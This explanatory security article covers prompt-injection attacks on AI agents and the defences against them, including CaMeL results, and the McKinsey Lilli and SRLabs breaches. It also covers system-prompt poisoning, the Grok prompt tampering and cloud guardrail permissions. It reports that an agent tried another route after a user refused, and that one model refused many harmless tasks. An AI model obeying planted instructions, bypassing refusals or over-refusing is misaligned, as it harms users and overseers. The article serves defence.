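TicketOracle's own event data is at a private network address, so a ban on all private addresses would break the assistant. Because the administration program runs on the same machine, the request would never pass through a firewall at the edge of the network. The rule has to apply on the machine itself or in the code that fetches pages. The administration program should also require a login.

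### A chatbot asked to summarise a log

Mandiant found a related flaw in its own engagements. Kutscher (2026) reports in a single sentence of *New Mandiant AI security report* that log-based SSRF attacks gained unauthorised access to cloud resources when someone asked a chatbot to summarise an application log.

Logs often record text that visitors send, such as the page address they request, so an attacker can plant text in a log without access to it. The chatbot may then have fetched an address it found there, possibly that of the cloud's *metadata service*, an internal address where programs collect the temporary credentials for their role. But Kutscher doesn't confirm any of this or name the resources, so the case shows only that a harmless-looking request can lead to cloud access. A chatbot that summarises logs has no obvious need to fetch web addresses, and without that ability it couldn't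 have sent the forged requests.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Some assistants need powerful tools and also have to process text from strangers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

Suppose a shop employee asks an assistant to summarise today's supplier emails and send the summary to her manager. One email contains a planted instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the results of the last, so it might comply.

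In a *plan-then-execute* design, the model first writes a plan from the employee's request alone: read the emails, summarise them, and send the summary to the manager. The orchestrator runs only these steps, so the planted text can't add another. It can't change the recipient either, because the plan already contains the manager's address. But it can still alter the summary, perhaps by adding an instruction to pay a false invoice.

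The *dual LLM* design, which Willison proposed in 2023, also separates the model that reads from the one that acts. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. If the employee wants to reply to an address given in a supplier's email, the quarantined model finds the address and the orchestrator stores it under a label. The privileged model uses only the label when it has the orchestrator send the reply. An instruction planted in the email therefore can't change which steps the privileged model chooses, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

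### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, addresses this gap. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a separate interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

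For example, the shop could label its customer list as readable only by staff. If a planted email made the assistant attach that list to a reply to a supplier, the policy would deny the call because the supplier isn't on the staff. A simpler permission to send email would have allowed it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same weakness in *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. If a sandbox permits email, an injection can send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

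CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including that instruction, into its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, passes such data between agents separately from the instructions, so no privileged model receives it.

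### Security against completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and multi-CaMeL on 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 949 combinations of task and attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking. "Single" means CaMeL in each agent, and "multi" means multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, single | Attacks, multi | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, single | Tasks, multi |
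|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to write its program before seeing any results. If a result shows that another step is necessary, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. Stronger models anticipate more of these situations, which is the researchers' main reply to the objection that CaMeL makes agents less useful. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

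For GPT-5.5, though, the table shows a drawback and no benefit, because none of the attacks worked on it even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on that result, because the attacks came from a fixed collection and a large red-teaming competition had found successful attacks against every frontier model tested. The warning is reasonable, given how badly published defences did against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. But it means the case for using CaMeL with the strongest models rests more on its design than on these measurements. The implementation's interpreter can also miss some indirect influences of untrusted data. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped to develop CaMeL.

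This test also left out CaMeL's policies and measured only whether attackers could change the agents' steps. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examines planted text that misleads the model without giving it instructions. The model mistakes a stranger's words for trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author, so the agent continues with the user's task but acts on false information. The researchers tried 108 such attacks on an agent running GPT-5.2 and measured its performance on 96 ordinary tasks.

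| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Ordinary planted instructions almost never worked on this agent, even without added defences, so a test that used only those would have missed the problem. Separating the two models without tracking the data still let 25.0% of the attacks through. CaMeL's normal tracking let through almost as many, 23.1%, because a bug removed the labels when the quarantined model extracted values.

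Strict tracking also follows indirect influence. Suppose a program marks an order as urgent if an email contains a certain word. The mark depends on the email, even though it isn't copied from it, so strict tracking labels it untrusted. The policies then block many more calls, including harmless ones. The agent completed 35 of the 96 tasks with strict tracking, compared with 83 without it. The losses that Peters-Gill and colleagues report don't include any caused by such policies, because their agents ran without them.

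### The work of writing policies

People also have to write the policies, because no practical method yet generates detailed, accurate ones automatically, according to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar upkeep for sandboxes, which need new configuration for every added capability.

Having users write permission policies doesn't solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares policies that people wrote in advance with approval of each step. Among the first 94 participants, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task called for) than step-by-step approval did.

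The best response is to build narrower agents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, but a customer-service assistant can work from a short list of fixed actions. For the shop's refund tool, three rules might be enough: the order must belong to the logged-in customer, the refund can't exceed the price paid, and the money must go back to the original card. A developer can write these rules in an afternoon, and the model can't override them.

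### Human approval

Many applications instead ask a person to approve each risky action. This can work if the person pays attention, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the blog Hyrax, which covered Anthropic's announcement, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic used the comparison to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier, so an independent test would be useful.

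People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, but participants who approved each step still let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%), a high failure rate for a final safeguard. The two tests used different actions and different people, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of fatigue.

Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. In 31, the prompts told users too little, for example by showing a command but not what it would do to their files. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach.

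Asking users for approval less often should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they read plans more carefully than single commands. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends using fixed rules to block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, so that a person decides only on the rest. The shop could let the assistant look up the customer's own orders freely, forbid payments to new accounts, and ask an employee to approve any refund above £200.

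The employee then needs accurate information. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, three coding agents asked for approval before running a harmful command, but the reasoning they displayed repeated the attacker's false data. The shop's orchestrator should therefore build the approval request from the tool call and the shop's own records, so that the employee isn't relying on the model's explanation alone. The request should show the order number, the amount and the card that will receive the money.

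## Reaching the database without going through the model

Having an employee approve large refunds protects the shop only from refunds that the assistant requests. An attacker who gets into the shop's servers another way, as Mandiant's testers got into the bank's, never encounters the guardrails, the tool policies or the employee. Two accounts from 2026 describe such routes in much more detail, one at the consultancy McKinsey and one at a large organisation that the testers don't name.

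### Twenty-two endpoints without a login

Lilli is an AI platform that McKinsey launched in 2023 for its staff, who use it to chat with a model, analyse documents and search the firm's research. On 28 February 2026, the security startup CodeWall targeted Lilli with an autonomous agent that looks for flaws and exploits them without a person directing each step. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March, CodeWall founder Paul Price writes that the agent began with only a domain name. He claims that within two hours it could read and write the entire production database, which holds the data from real use.

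The agent first found the public documentation for Lilli's API. It listed more than 200 endpoints, and 22 accepted requests without a login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database and had a SQL injection flaw. The agent sent it 15 trial requests, and each error message revealed a little more about the query behind it, until real records came back.

CodeWall describes no message to Lilli's model at any point, so the guardrails had nothing to check.

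These steps form a chain, but it is less clear how the later ones connect to it. The agent also found that Lilli returned employees' search histories without checking who requested them, a flaw known as an *insecure direct object reference*. CodeWall says the agent combined this flaw with the SQL injection but doesn't explain what the injection contributed. It may have supplied the employees' identifiers. Price also lists Lilli's system prompts among the findings "beyond the database", then writes that they were in the same database.

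In the Hacker News thread *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, an anonymous commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that Lilli had required a connection to McKinsey's private network about a year earlier. The claim is unconfirmed, but if it is right, the developers may have relied on the network to keep strangers out, and some endpoints lost their only protection when Lilli became reachable from the internet.

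### How a field name becomes part of a command

Suppose the online shop records what its customers search for. The browser sends each search as JSON, which pairs every value with a field name, such as "red" with "colour". The server's code then writes a database command that saves "red" in the "colour" column.

A parameterised query makes the value "red" safe. But its placeholders can hold only values, not column names, because the database has to know which columns a command uses before it can prepare the command. D'Angelo cites OWASP guidance on this distinction in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. If the code copies the field name straight from the request into the command, a customer can replace "colour" with a piece of SQL, and the database will treat it as part of the command. CodeWall reports that Lilli parameterised the values but copied the field names in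 this way.

An *allowlist* of names closes the gap. The developers list the columns that a search may use, say "product" and "colour", and the code looks up each field name from the request in that list. If the name is there, the code puts its own copy into the command, so text from the browser never becomes part of the command. Otherwise, the code rejects the request.

The list also stops attacks that contain no SQL. Without it, if the table has a column called "customer_id", a customer could send that field name and record a search under somebody else's number. A filter that only removes suspicious characters would allow this.

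Security tests can easily miss such a flaw. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian points out in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) that most tools and methods test the values and ignore the names. CodeWall ran OWASP's scanner, ZAP, against Lilli, and the scanner found nothing. Price told the technology news site The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

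| Step at McKinsey | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Strangers read the API documentation | A login for the documentation |
| 22 endpoints accepted requests without a login | A login check on every endpoint, unless somebody approves an exception |
| Field names became part of a SQL command | An allowlist of field names |
| Error messages revealed the query | A general message for the user, with the details only in the server's log |
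| The injection reached data unrelated to searches | A database account that can only add search records |
| The application returned other employees' search histories | A check that the history belongs to the logged-in user |

These controls differ in how much they protect. Hiding the documentation would only have slowed the agent down, because a web page's code often contains endpoint addresses. Login checks would have kept strangers out, but any of McKinsey's 43,000 employees could still have used the injection. The allowlist would have stopped everyone at this endpoint. A narrow database account would have helped even if another endpoint had a similar flaw, as long as that endpoint used one too.

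### Reachable, read and taken

A record is *reachable* if an attacker's access lets them open it, *read* once they have opened it, and *taken* once they have kept a copy. If an attacker gets into the shop's order table, counts two million orders, opens ten and saves no copies, then two million are reachable, ten are read and none are taken.

CodeWall's figures are mostly of the first kind.

| Data | Amount | What the accounts say about reading |
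|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | No number given |
| Files | 728,000 | The agent obtained a list of names |
| User accounts | 57,000 | The agent received at least one real employee identifier |
| Passages from reference documents | 3.68 million | No number given |
| Model configurations, including system prompts | 95 | CodeWall describes what they contained |

An attacker can learn the size of a database without reading much of it. In the slowest kind of *blind* SQL injection, each request gets only a yes or a no. An attacker can still find any message count up to 67 million in 26 requests, by repeatedly asking whether it is above the midpoint of the remaining range. Reading text takes far longer. Each character takes seven requests, so a 200-character message takes 1,400, and 46.5 million such messages would take about 65 billion. These numbers are only an illustration, because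 the agent probably got more than a yes or a no from Lilli's detailed error messages. But a count of 46.5 million messages is not evidence that anyone read them.

On 11 March, McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and said it had fixed the problem within hours. It added that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

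This statement doesn't mention employees' details, their search histories or Lilli's prompts, so it doesn't contradict CodeWall's report that the agent read some of these. The two accounts would conflict if the agent had opened chats about client work. CodeWall says staff discuss client engagements on Lilli, but doesn't say whether the agent opened any of those chats.

A finding of "no evidence" also means little unless the logs would have recorded the access, and McKinsey doesn't describe its logs. According to D'Angelo, the firm gave The Register the same finding on 9 March, eight days after CodeWall's first email. Lilli had been in use for more than two years. Kiledjian thinks the nine days between discovery and publication were a short time to do a full forensic review and check whether somebody else had already used the flaw.

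Whether the files were exposed is also disputed. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey said the files were stored separately and were never at risk. CodeWall writes that the file names came with direct download addresses. Even if nobody could open the files, their contents may still have been exposed, because search systems like Lilli's copy documents into short passages that the model can use. CodeWall says it could reach 3.68 million of those passages.

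Neither side reports that anyone took data in bulk. CodeWall says it limited access to what it needed to confirm each flaw and determine its scope. Later coverage often did not distinguish the data CodeWall could have accessed from the data it did access. For example, DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) reports that the agent accessed more than 46.5 million messages and 728,000 files.

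### How strong the evidence is

Kiledjian finds the vulnerability credible, and McKinsey's confirmation supports him, but he has doubts about the scale. CodeWall published no screenshots or technical demonstration, and nothing showing what the database account was allowed to do.

The missing permissions matter most for the claim of full write access. The flawed endpoint saved searches, so its account must have been able to write to at least one table. Editing the table of system prompts would have let an attacker change how Lilli answered everyone, but the account may not have had permission to do that. Even with permission, an attacker would usually need a connection that accepts several commands at once, as Anthropic's reference connector did, to turn a command that adds a row into one that edits another table. CodeWall doesn't report changing anything. Leaving a live system unchanged was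 the right decision, but it means the claim is untested.

Kiledjian also questions the speed. Blind injection is normally slow, and he doesn't think CodeWall's account is detailed enough to support full read and write access after two hours and 15 attempts. However, the count of 15 attempts stops at the first live records. If the error messages then returned data directly, counting tables and sampling a few rows within two hours is plausible. The Stack reports that the whole attack used $20 worth of model output.

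A Hacker News commenter who identified himself as CodeWall's founder wrote that a language model had produced most of the post's factual content from the agent's findings. Models sometimes overstate results, so the figures needed checking. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication, which is some reassurance, but McKinsey has never publicly confirmed the figures.

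CodeWall also had a commercial reason to publish large numbers. It sells autonomous security testing, and its post ends with an invitation to potential customers. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* calls the hack a "calling card". Price was the company's only employee at the time, according to the Financial Times. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* presents the McKinsey intrusion as a demonstration of the product.

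### Whether McKinsey had authorised the test

McKinsey did not hire CodeWall, but it has a disclosure policy on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of flaws. Price told The Stack that following this policy counts, "in our view", as explicit authorisation. When he reported the flaw, after the agent had already been in the database, he also asked McKinsey for *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against a researcher who has followed the rules.

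Kiledjian objects that a disclosure policy is not blanket permission to explore a production database, and that nobody had shown Lilli was within the policy's scope. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* support his general point, because they leave each company to define the scope and conditions of its own programme.

Later reporting doesn't settle whether McKinsey authorised the test. In an update of 16 April, DHInsights states that the hack was part of McKinsey's programme, which invites people to test "designated" systems, but it gives no source and doesn't say that McKinsey had designated Lilli. Price's statement that McKinsey agreed on a publication date suggests that the firm accepted the disclosure, but it could have done so without having authorised the test. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes the access as "reportedly" unauthorised.

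Even if Lilli was in scope, the agent may have gone further than the policy allowed. Some policies, such as that of the US government's Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), require researchers to stop testing as soon as they discover a vulnerability or exposed nonpublic data. Under that rule, the agent should have stopped at the first real employee identifier at the latest. CodeWall says the agent continued until the full scale was clear. It also told the Financial Times that the agent automatically stopped trying to access files, which suggests it had some limits. But MCC's rule doesn't bind McKinsey, whose own policy may be more permissive.

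Kiledjian is also troubled that the agent chose its own target. CodeWall promotes the attack this way, but Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations with public disclosure policies, among other criteria. Since he set the criteria and CodeWall decided to act on the model's suggestion, CodeWall is responsible for the choice.

### An error page that contained the administrator's password

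The reports about McKinsey prompted SRLabs to look at another company's assistant. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx call this a routine review of a publicly accessible system. They don't say that the company had asked for the review, and they don't cite a disclosure policy, but they reported the flaws and the company fixed them.

The testers found the address of the assistant's server in the code of its web page. This was not a flaw in itself, since a browser needs the address to send requests. The server ran on Django, a common framework for building web applications, and the developers had left Django's *debug mode* on. In this mode, a server error produces a page of technical details to help developers find the cause. Debug mode is useful on a developer's own computer, but this server was on the public internet.

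One malformed request, sent without a login, produced the page. The page listed every endpoint and displayed the system prompt and the server's *environment variables* (settings that a program receives when it starts), including the administrator's username and password.

The testers used these credentials to log in to Django's administration panel, which was open to the internet, required no second proof of identity and didn't limit login attempts. According to Rehme and colleagues, the password was also on Wikipedia's list of common passwords. Turning off debug mode would have removed the easiest way in, but an attacker might still have guessed the password.

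The panel gave the testers access to every conversation between users and the assistant, and to the files users had uploaded. They could also have deleted accounts or changed the assistant's persona, model parameters and behaviour settings, but they don't report changing anything.

The panel also displayed unencrypted tokens that Microsoft Entra ID, the organisation's login service, had issued to individual users. The tokens were still valid, and one gave permission to read the profile of everyone in the company directory, not only that of the token's user. The testers confirmed this with a single sample request, which returned full profile data.

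The directory contained millions of accounts, including those of former employees. The testers could reach millions of profiles and report reading a sample. This claim is more careful than CodeWall's about Lilli, but outsiders can't check it because SRLabs doesn't name the organisation.

Unlike parts of CodeWall's account, this one shows what each step contributed to the next.

| Step in SRLabs' case | Control that would have stopped it |
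|---|---|
| A malformed request produced a debug page | Debug mode off in production |
| The page contained the administrator's password | No administrator password in the environment variables |
| The password opened the panel from the internet | A second proof of identity, and access only from the company's network |
| The panel displayed usable identity tokens | Encrypted storage, and no tokens in the panel |
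| One user's token opened the whole directory | Permission to read only that user's own profile |

The second control takes little work. An application can check a login against a *hash*, a scrambled form of the password that is hard to reverse, so it doesn't need to keep the password itself. With the last control, a stolen token would have revealed one person's profile instead of millions, even after all the other controls had failed.

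### Ordinary flaws with more behind them

Many security people regard such cases as ordinary web security. Willison wrote on Hacker News that he was a bit disappointed that the Lilli case was a run-of-the-mill SQL injection, because he had hoped for a high-profile prompt injection he could point to. Every control in the two tables is older than LLM applications. The same kind of flaw occurs where no model is involved. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72851* describes one in Budibase, a platform for building companies' internal tools. Anyone could send JSON that became part of a database command, which then ran with credentials the application's builder had stored.

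CodeWall's next target, Boston Consulting Group, supports this reading too. *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes an endpoint that ran any SQL command without a login, so the agent didn't need an injection. The post's headline figure is 3.17 trillion rows of data. According to Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group*, BCG said the flaw affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymised, public data. If that is right, the number of rows is a poor measure of the harm.

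On the other reading, AI deployments make old flaws more damaging because they collect so much in one place. D'Angelo accepts that the entry point at McKinsey was ordinary but argues that its consequences were not, since the same backend apparently held the prompts, search data and users' histories. Rehme and colleagues make a similar point about credentials. An assistant needs access to the documents and calendars it reads, so one leaked page can give an attacker access to systems far beyond the assistant.

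A default password can put the keys to several other services at risk. The cloud-security company Wiz surveyed LiteLLM gateways, programs that pass a company's requests to several model providers and so may hold its keys for all of them. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways accepted the same example administrator key. In Wiz's tests, this access could extend to the company's cloud permissions.

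Conversations accumulate in the same way. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) discusses Lilli alongside Sears Home Services, a US repair company that left three databases from its customer chatbot and voice assistant open without a password. The databases contained 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings. In April, CodeWall reported that it could view nearly 10,000 conversations with a chatbot at the consultancy Bain, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*. Bain disputes the scope CodeWall reported.

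None of these sources compares AI applications with similar software that has no model, so they don't show that AI deployments are worse on average. Call centres recorded customers long before chatbots existed, and SRLabs' testers think the exposed tokens came from the platform's login feature, which many ordinary websites also have. Lilli had been running for two years and had been through outside tests, so haste, which Rehme and colleagues blame for weak infrastructure, is a poor explanation in its case.

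The second reading is strongest where stored text controls how the application behaves. In most older applications, an attacker with access to the database could steal or falsify records, but usually had to change the program's code or settings to change its behaviour. In an LLM application, the system prompt may be stored in the database, where an attacker with write access could edit it and change how the application behaves.

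Both readings lead to the same repairs at the entry point, but the second adds a reason to separate the data behind it. The shop can keep its search log, customer chats and system prompts under different database accounts. A flaw in the search log would then expose people's searches, but the attacker would need another flaw to read the chats or change the prompts.

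## Changing the model's behaviour through stored prompts and settings

An attacker who can edit the shop's system prompt doesn't have to trick the model, because the orchestrator delivers the attacker's text as the shop's own instructions. The model then gives that text the priority it was trained to give the operator's instructions. The edit also affects customers who have had no contact with the attacker.

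### Six levels of model control

How far an attacker's control extends depends on what they can write to.

| Write access to | What it changes | Whom it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The messages the model receives in that session | One user | Until the session ends |
| Documents or memory | The text that retrieval adds to the prompt | Anyone whose question retrieves the text, or the one user a memory belongs to | Until somebody removes the text and its indexed copies |
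| The system prompt | The operator's standing instructions | Every user of the assistant | Until somebody restores the prompt |
| Guardrail and tool settings | What the filters block and which actions the model can request | Every user of any application that shares the settings | Until somebody restores the settings |
| The choice of model | Which model receives the prompts | Every user of the application | Until somebody switches back |
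| The weights | The numbers that determine the model's output | Every application that loads the changed model | Until somebody replaces the model file |

The harm doesn't always grow in this order. Mandiant's testers forged one conversation and could change bank accounts, while an edited system prompt might only make a chatbot rude. The harm depends largely on where the developers put their rules. If the shop's £200 refund limit is a sentence in the system prompt, an edit can remove it for everyone, but no prompt edit can change a limit set in the refund tool's code.

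An attacker can weaken an application without changing its instructions by switching the model, because some models resist attacks far better than others, as Cisco's tests showed. Someone who breaks into a company like the shop usually can't access the model's weights, because the shop rents its model from a provider and stores only the model's name.

Restoring a setting doesn't always end the damage. If altered instructions made the assistant save false notes in customers' memories, those notes remain after the shop repairs the prompt.

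### What an edited system prompt can do

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, assume that an attacker can already edit the prompt and examine what follows. Let *s* be the original prompt, *s*′ the edited one, *x* a user's message and *f*(*s*, *x*) the model's reply. They count an edit as poisoning if there is a set *X* of messages such that

*f*(*s*′, *x*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *x*) for every *x* in *X*

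This definition is too broad, because it includes harmless corrections, and it includes edits for which *X* contains only one message. But the size of *X* is a useful measure of how much of the application's work an edit affects.

The tests covered five models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on five tasks, such as sorting spam and finding flaws in program code. Plain instructions worked on every model and task. For example, when the system prompt stated that the submitted code contained no vulnerabilities, the model stopped reporting ones it had previously found. False examples in the prompt mostly affected how the model handled similar messages, but they affected a wider range of messages when the model also received earlier turns of the conversation.

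The subtlest edit added examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. The examples compared decimals by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers, which correctly ranks 9.8 above 9.7 but wrongly ranks 7.18 above 7.8. A reviewer who checked only the answers would approve them. This edit worked well on models without special reasoning training, less well on large reasoning models and poorly on a small one.

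Users could do little to prevent the errors. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help, and detailed guidance from the user worked only in arithmetic. Customers can't normally see the system prompt, so they would have no reason to give such guidance.

Guo and Cai grade each attack as highly, partly or not effective and don't give success rates. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may detect faulty reasoning more often. They are less likely to resist a plain instruction, because developers train them to follow the operator's instructions, which is also why the attack needed no jailbreak.

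### Lilli's 95 configurations

CodeWall reports that Lilli had 95 model configurations across 12 model types. The configurations contained system prompts and guardrails, and revealed which models McKinsey used, including fine-tuned ones. Editing them could therefore have changed the system prompts, and perhaps the guardrails and the choice of model. Edits could not have changed any model's weights, because a configuration only refers to a model.

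It is also unclear from the number 95 how many people one edit would have affected. CodeWall counted 384,000 AI assistants on the platform but doesn't say how many used each configuration. Some configurations may have been for tests or retired versions.

CodeWall writes that an attacker "could have" rewritten the prompts through the SQL injection, without deploying or changing any code, but it reports no actual rewrite. The claim depends on the database account's permissions, which are unpublished, and on how Lilli loaded its prompts. An edit would have taken effect immediately if Lilli read the prompts from the database for every message, but only after a restart if it loaded them at startup. It would have had no effect if the live prompts came with the program's code and the database held only a copy.

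The consequences that CodeWall lists call for similar caution. Altered financial advice is plausible, given what plain instructions did in Guo and Cai's tests. But a rewritten prompt could make Lilli "ignore access controls" only if those controls were instructions to the model, because checks in the application's code would have kept working.

The evidence from SRLabs' engagement is stronger because the administration panel that Rehme and colleagues reached was designed for editing the assistant's settings, so they didn't need to turn a search request into a write to another table. They did not report testing an edit either, so neither case shows that the model's behaviour changed.

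### Whether an edited prompt leaves a trace

CodeWall says that a modified prompt, unlike a compromised server, "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, because the trail depends on the database's audit logging and on whether the company versions its configurations and looks for anomalies.

The way ordinary databases work supports his objection. Most write every change to a *transaction log* before applying it, so they can recover from a crash. An edit to a prompt would appear there, though the database may delete the log within days and few people read it. Many databases can also record the commands they receive. By default, PostgreSQL records only the commands that fail. If Lilli ran on PostgreSQL with its default settings, trial requests that caused database errors would have left entries even if a later successful edit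 had not.

An *audit trigger* is more useful. This is a small program inside the database that runs whenever somebody changes a chosen table. For the shop's prompts, it could save the old text, the new text, the time and the database account. The account name alone might not identify the intruder, since many applications use one account for all their users. But if the account that records customers' searches edits the system prompt at three in the morning, that edit is suspicious whoever made it.

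An intruder with administrator rights could switch the trigger off and delete its records, so the database should send copies to a system that its own accounts can't alter. McKinsey hasn't described what Lilli's database recorded, so outsiders can't tell whether a rewrite would have left a trace there. CodeWall is right, though, that monitoring only for changed files and unusual processes on a server would miss an edited row.

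### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions publicly on the social network X. For several hours in May 2025, it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, says that someone made an unauthorised modification to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company reversed the modification.

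No red team was involved, and nothing in xAI's account suggests a database flaw. The case shows that one edit to a live prompt can affect people who asked about something else and anyone who reads the public replies. It is less useful for understanding how an attacker might get in. The heise online article *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had such access or why nobody noticed at first. Grok's output attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a model's reply is not evidence of who edited its prompt.

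An employee had caused a similar problem three months earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok had temporarily refused to use sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had changed the prompt, thinking it would help, without asking anyone to confirm it. Users found the instruction because they could read Grok's system prompt.

After the May incident, xAI announced three controls:

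- publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change
- additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review
- a team on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss.

Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to an "upstream code path" on 7 July had changed the bot's behaviour. According to KEYT, the change was active for 16 hours, and xAI blamed particular instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison noticed that this instruction was missing from xAI's published prompt history. He concluded that publishing prompts by hand was inadequate and that xAI should update the public copy automatically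 whenever it deploys a new prompt.

The public could therefore review a file that didn't match what the model received. Publication still has some value, since Willison (2025) could point to the exact line xAI added when it changed the prompt again that month. But a check is reliable only if it covers the final text and settings, after the application's code has made all its changes.

### Cloud permissions over prompts and guardrails

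Many companies store these settings in a cloud service. On AWS's Bedrock, an administrator can let an account use a guardrail or prompt without letting it change them. In an article for The Hacker News (2026), Eli Shparaga of the security company XM Cyber describes what attackers could do with permission to change guardrails and prompts.

| Permission to | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| Update or delete a guardrail | Lower its thresholds, drop forbidden topics or remove it |
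| Update a managed prompt | Change the instructions of every agent and workflow that uses it |
| Update an agent | Rewrite its base prompt and, with one more permission, attach a new tool |
| Update a function's code | Change what an existing tool does, while the agent's own settings stay the same |
| Update a workflow | Copy data to another destination or alter a step that checks authorisation |
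| Change the logging settings | Redirect the record of every prompt to the attacker's storage |

The table lists permissions that work as AWS intended, not flaws in Bedrock. Shparaga gives no figures on how many companies grant them too widely, but one stolen credential may be enough to change the model's behaviour. After an attacker lowers a guardrail's thresholds, the shop's orchestrator still calls the guardrail, but the guardrail lets more through. A changed prompt takes effect without a new deployment, so monitoring that examines only deployments would miss it.

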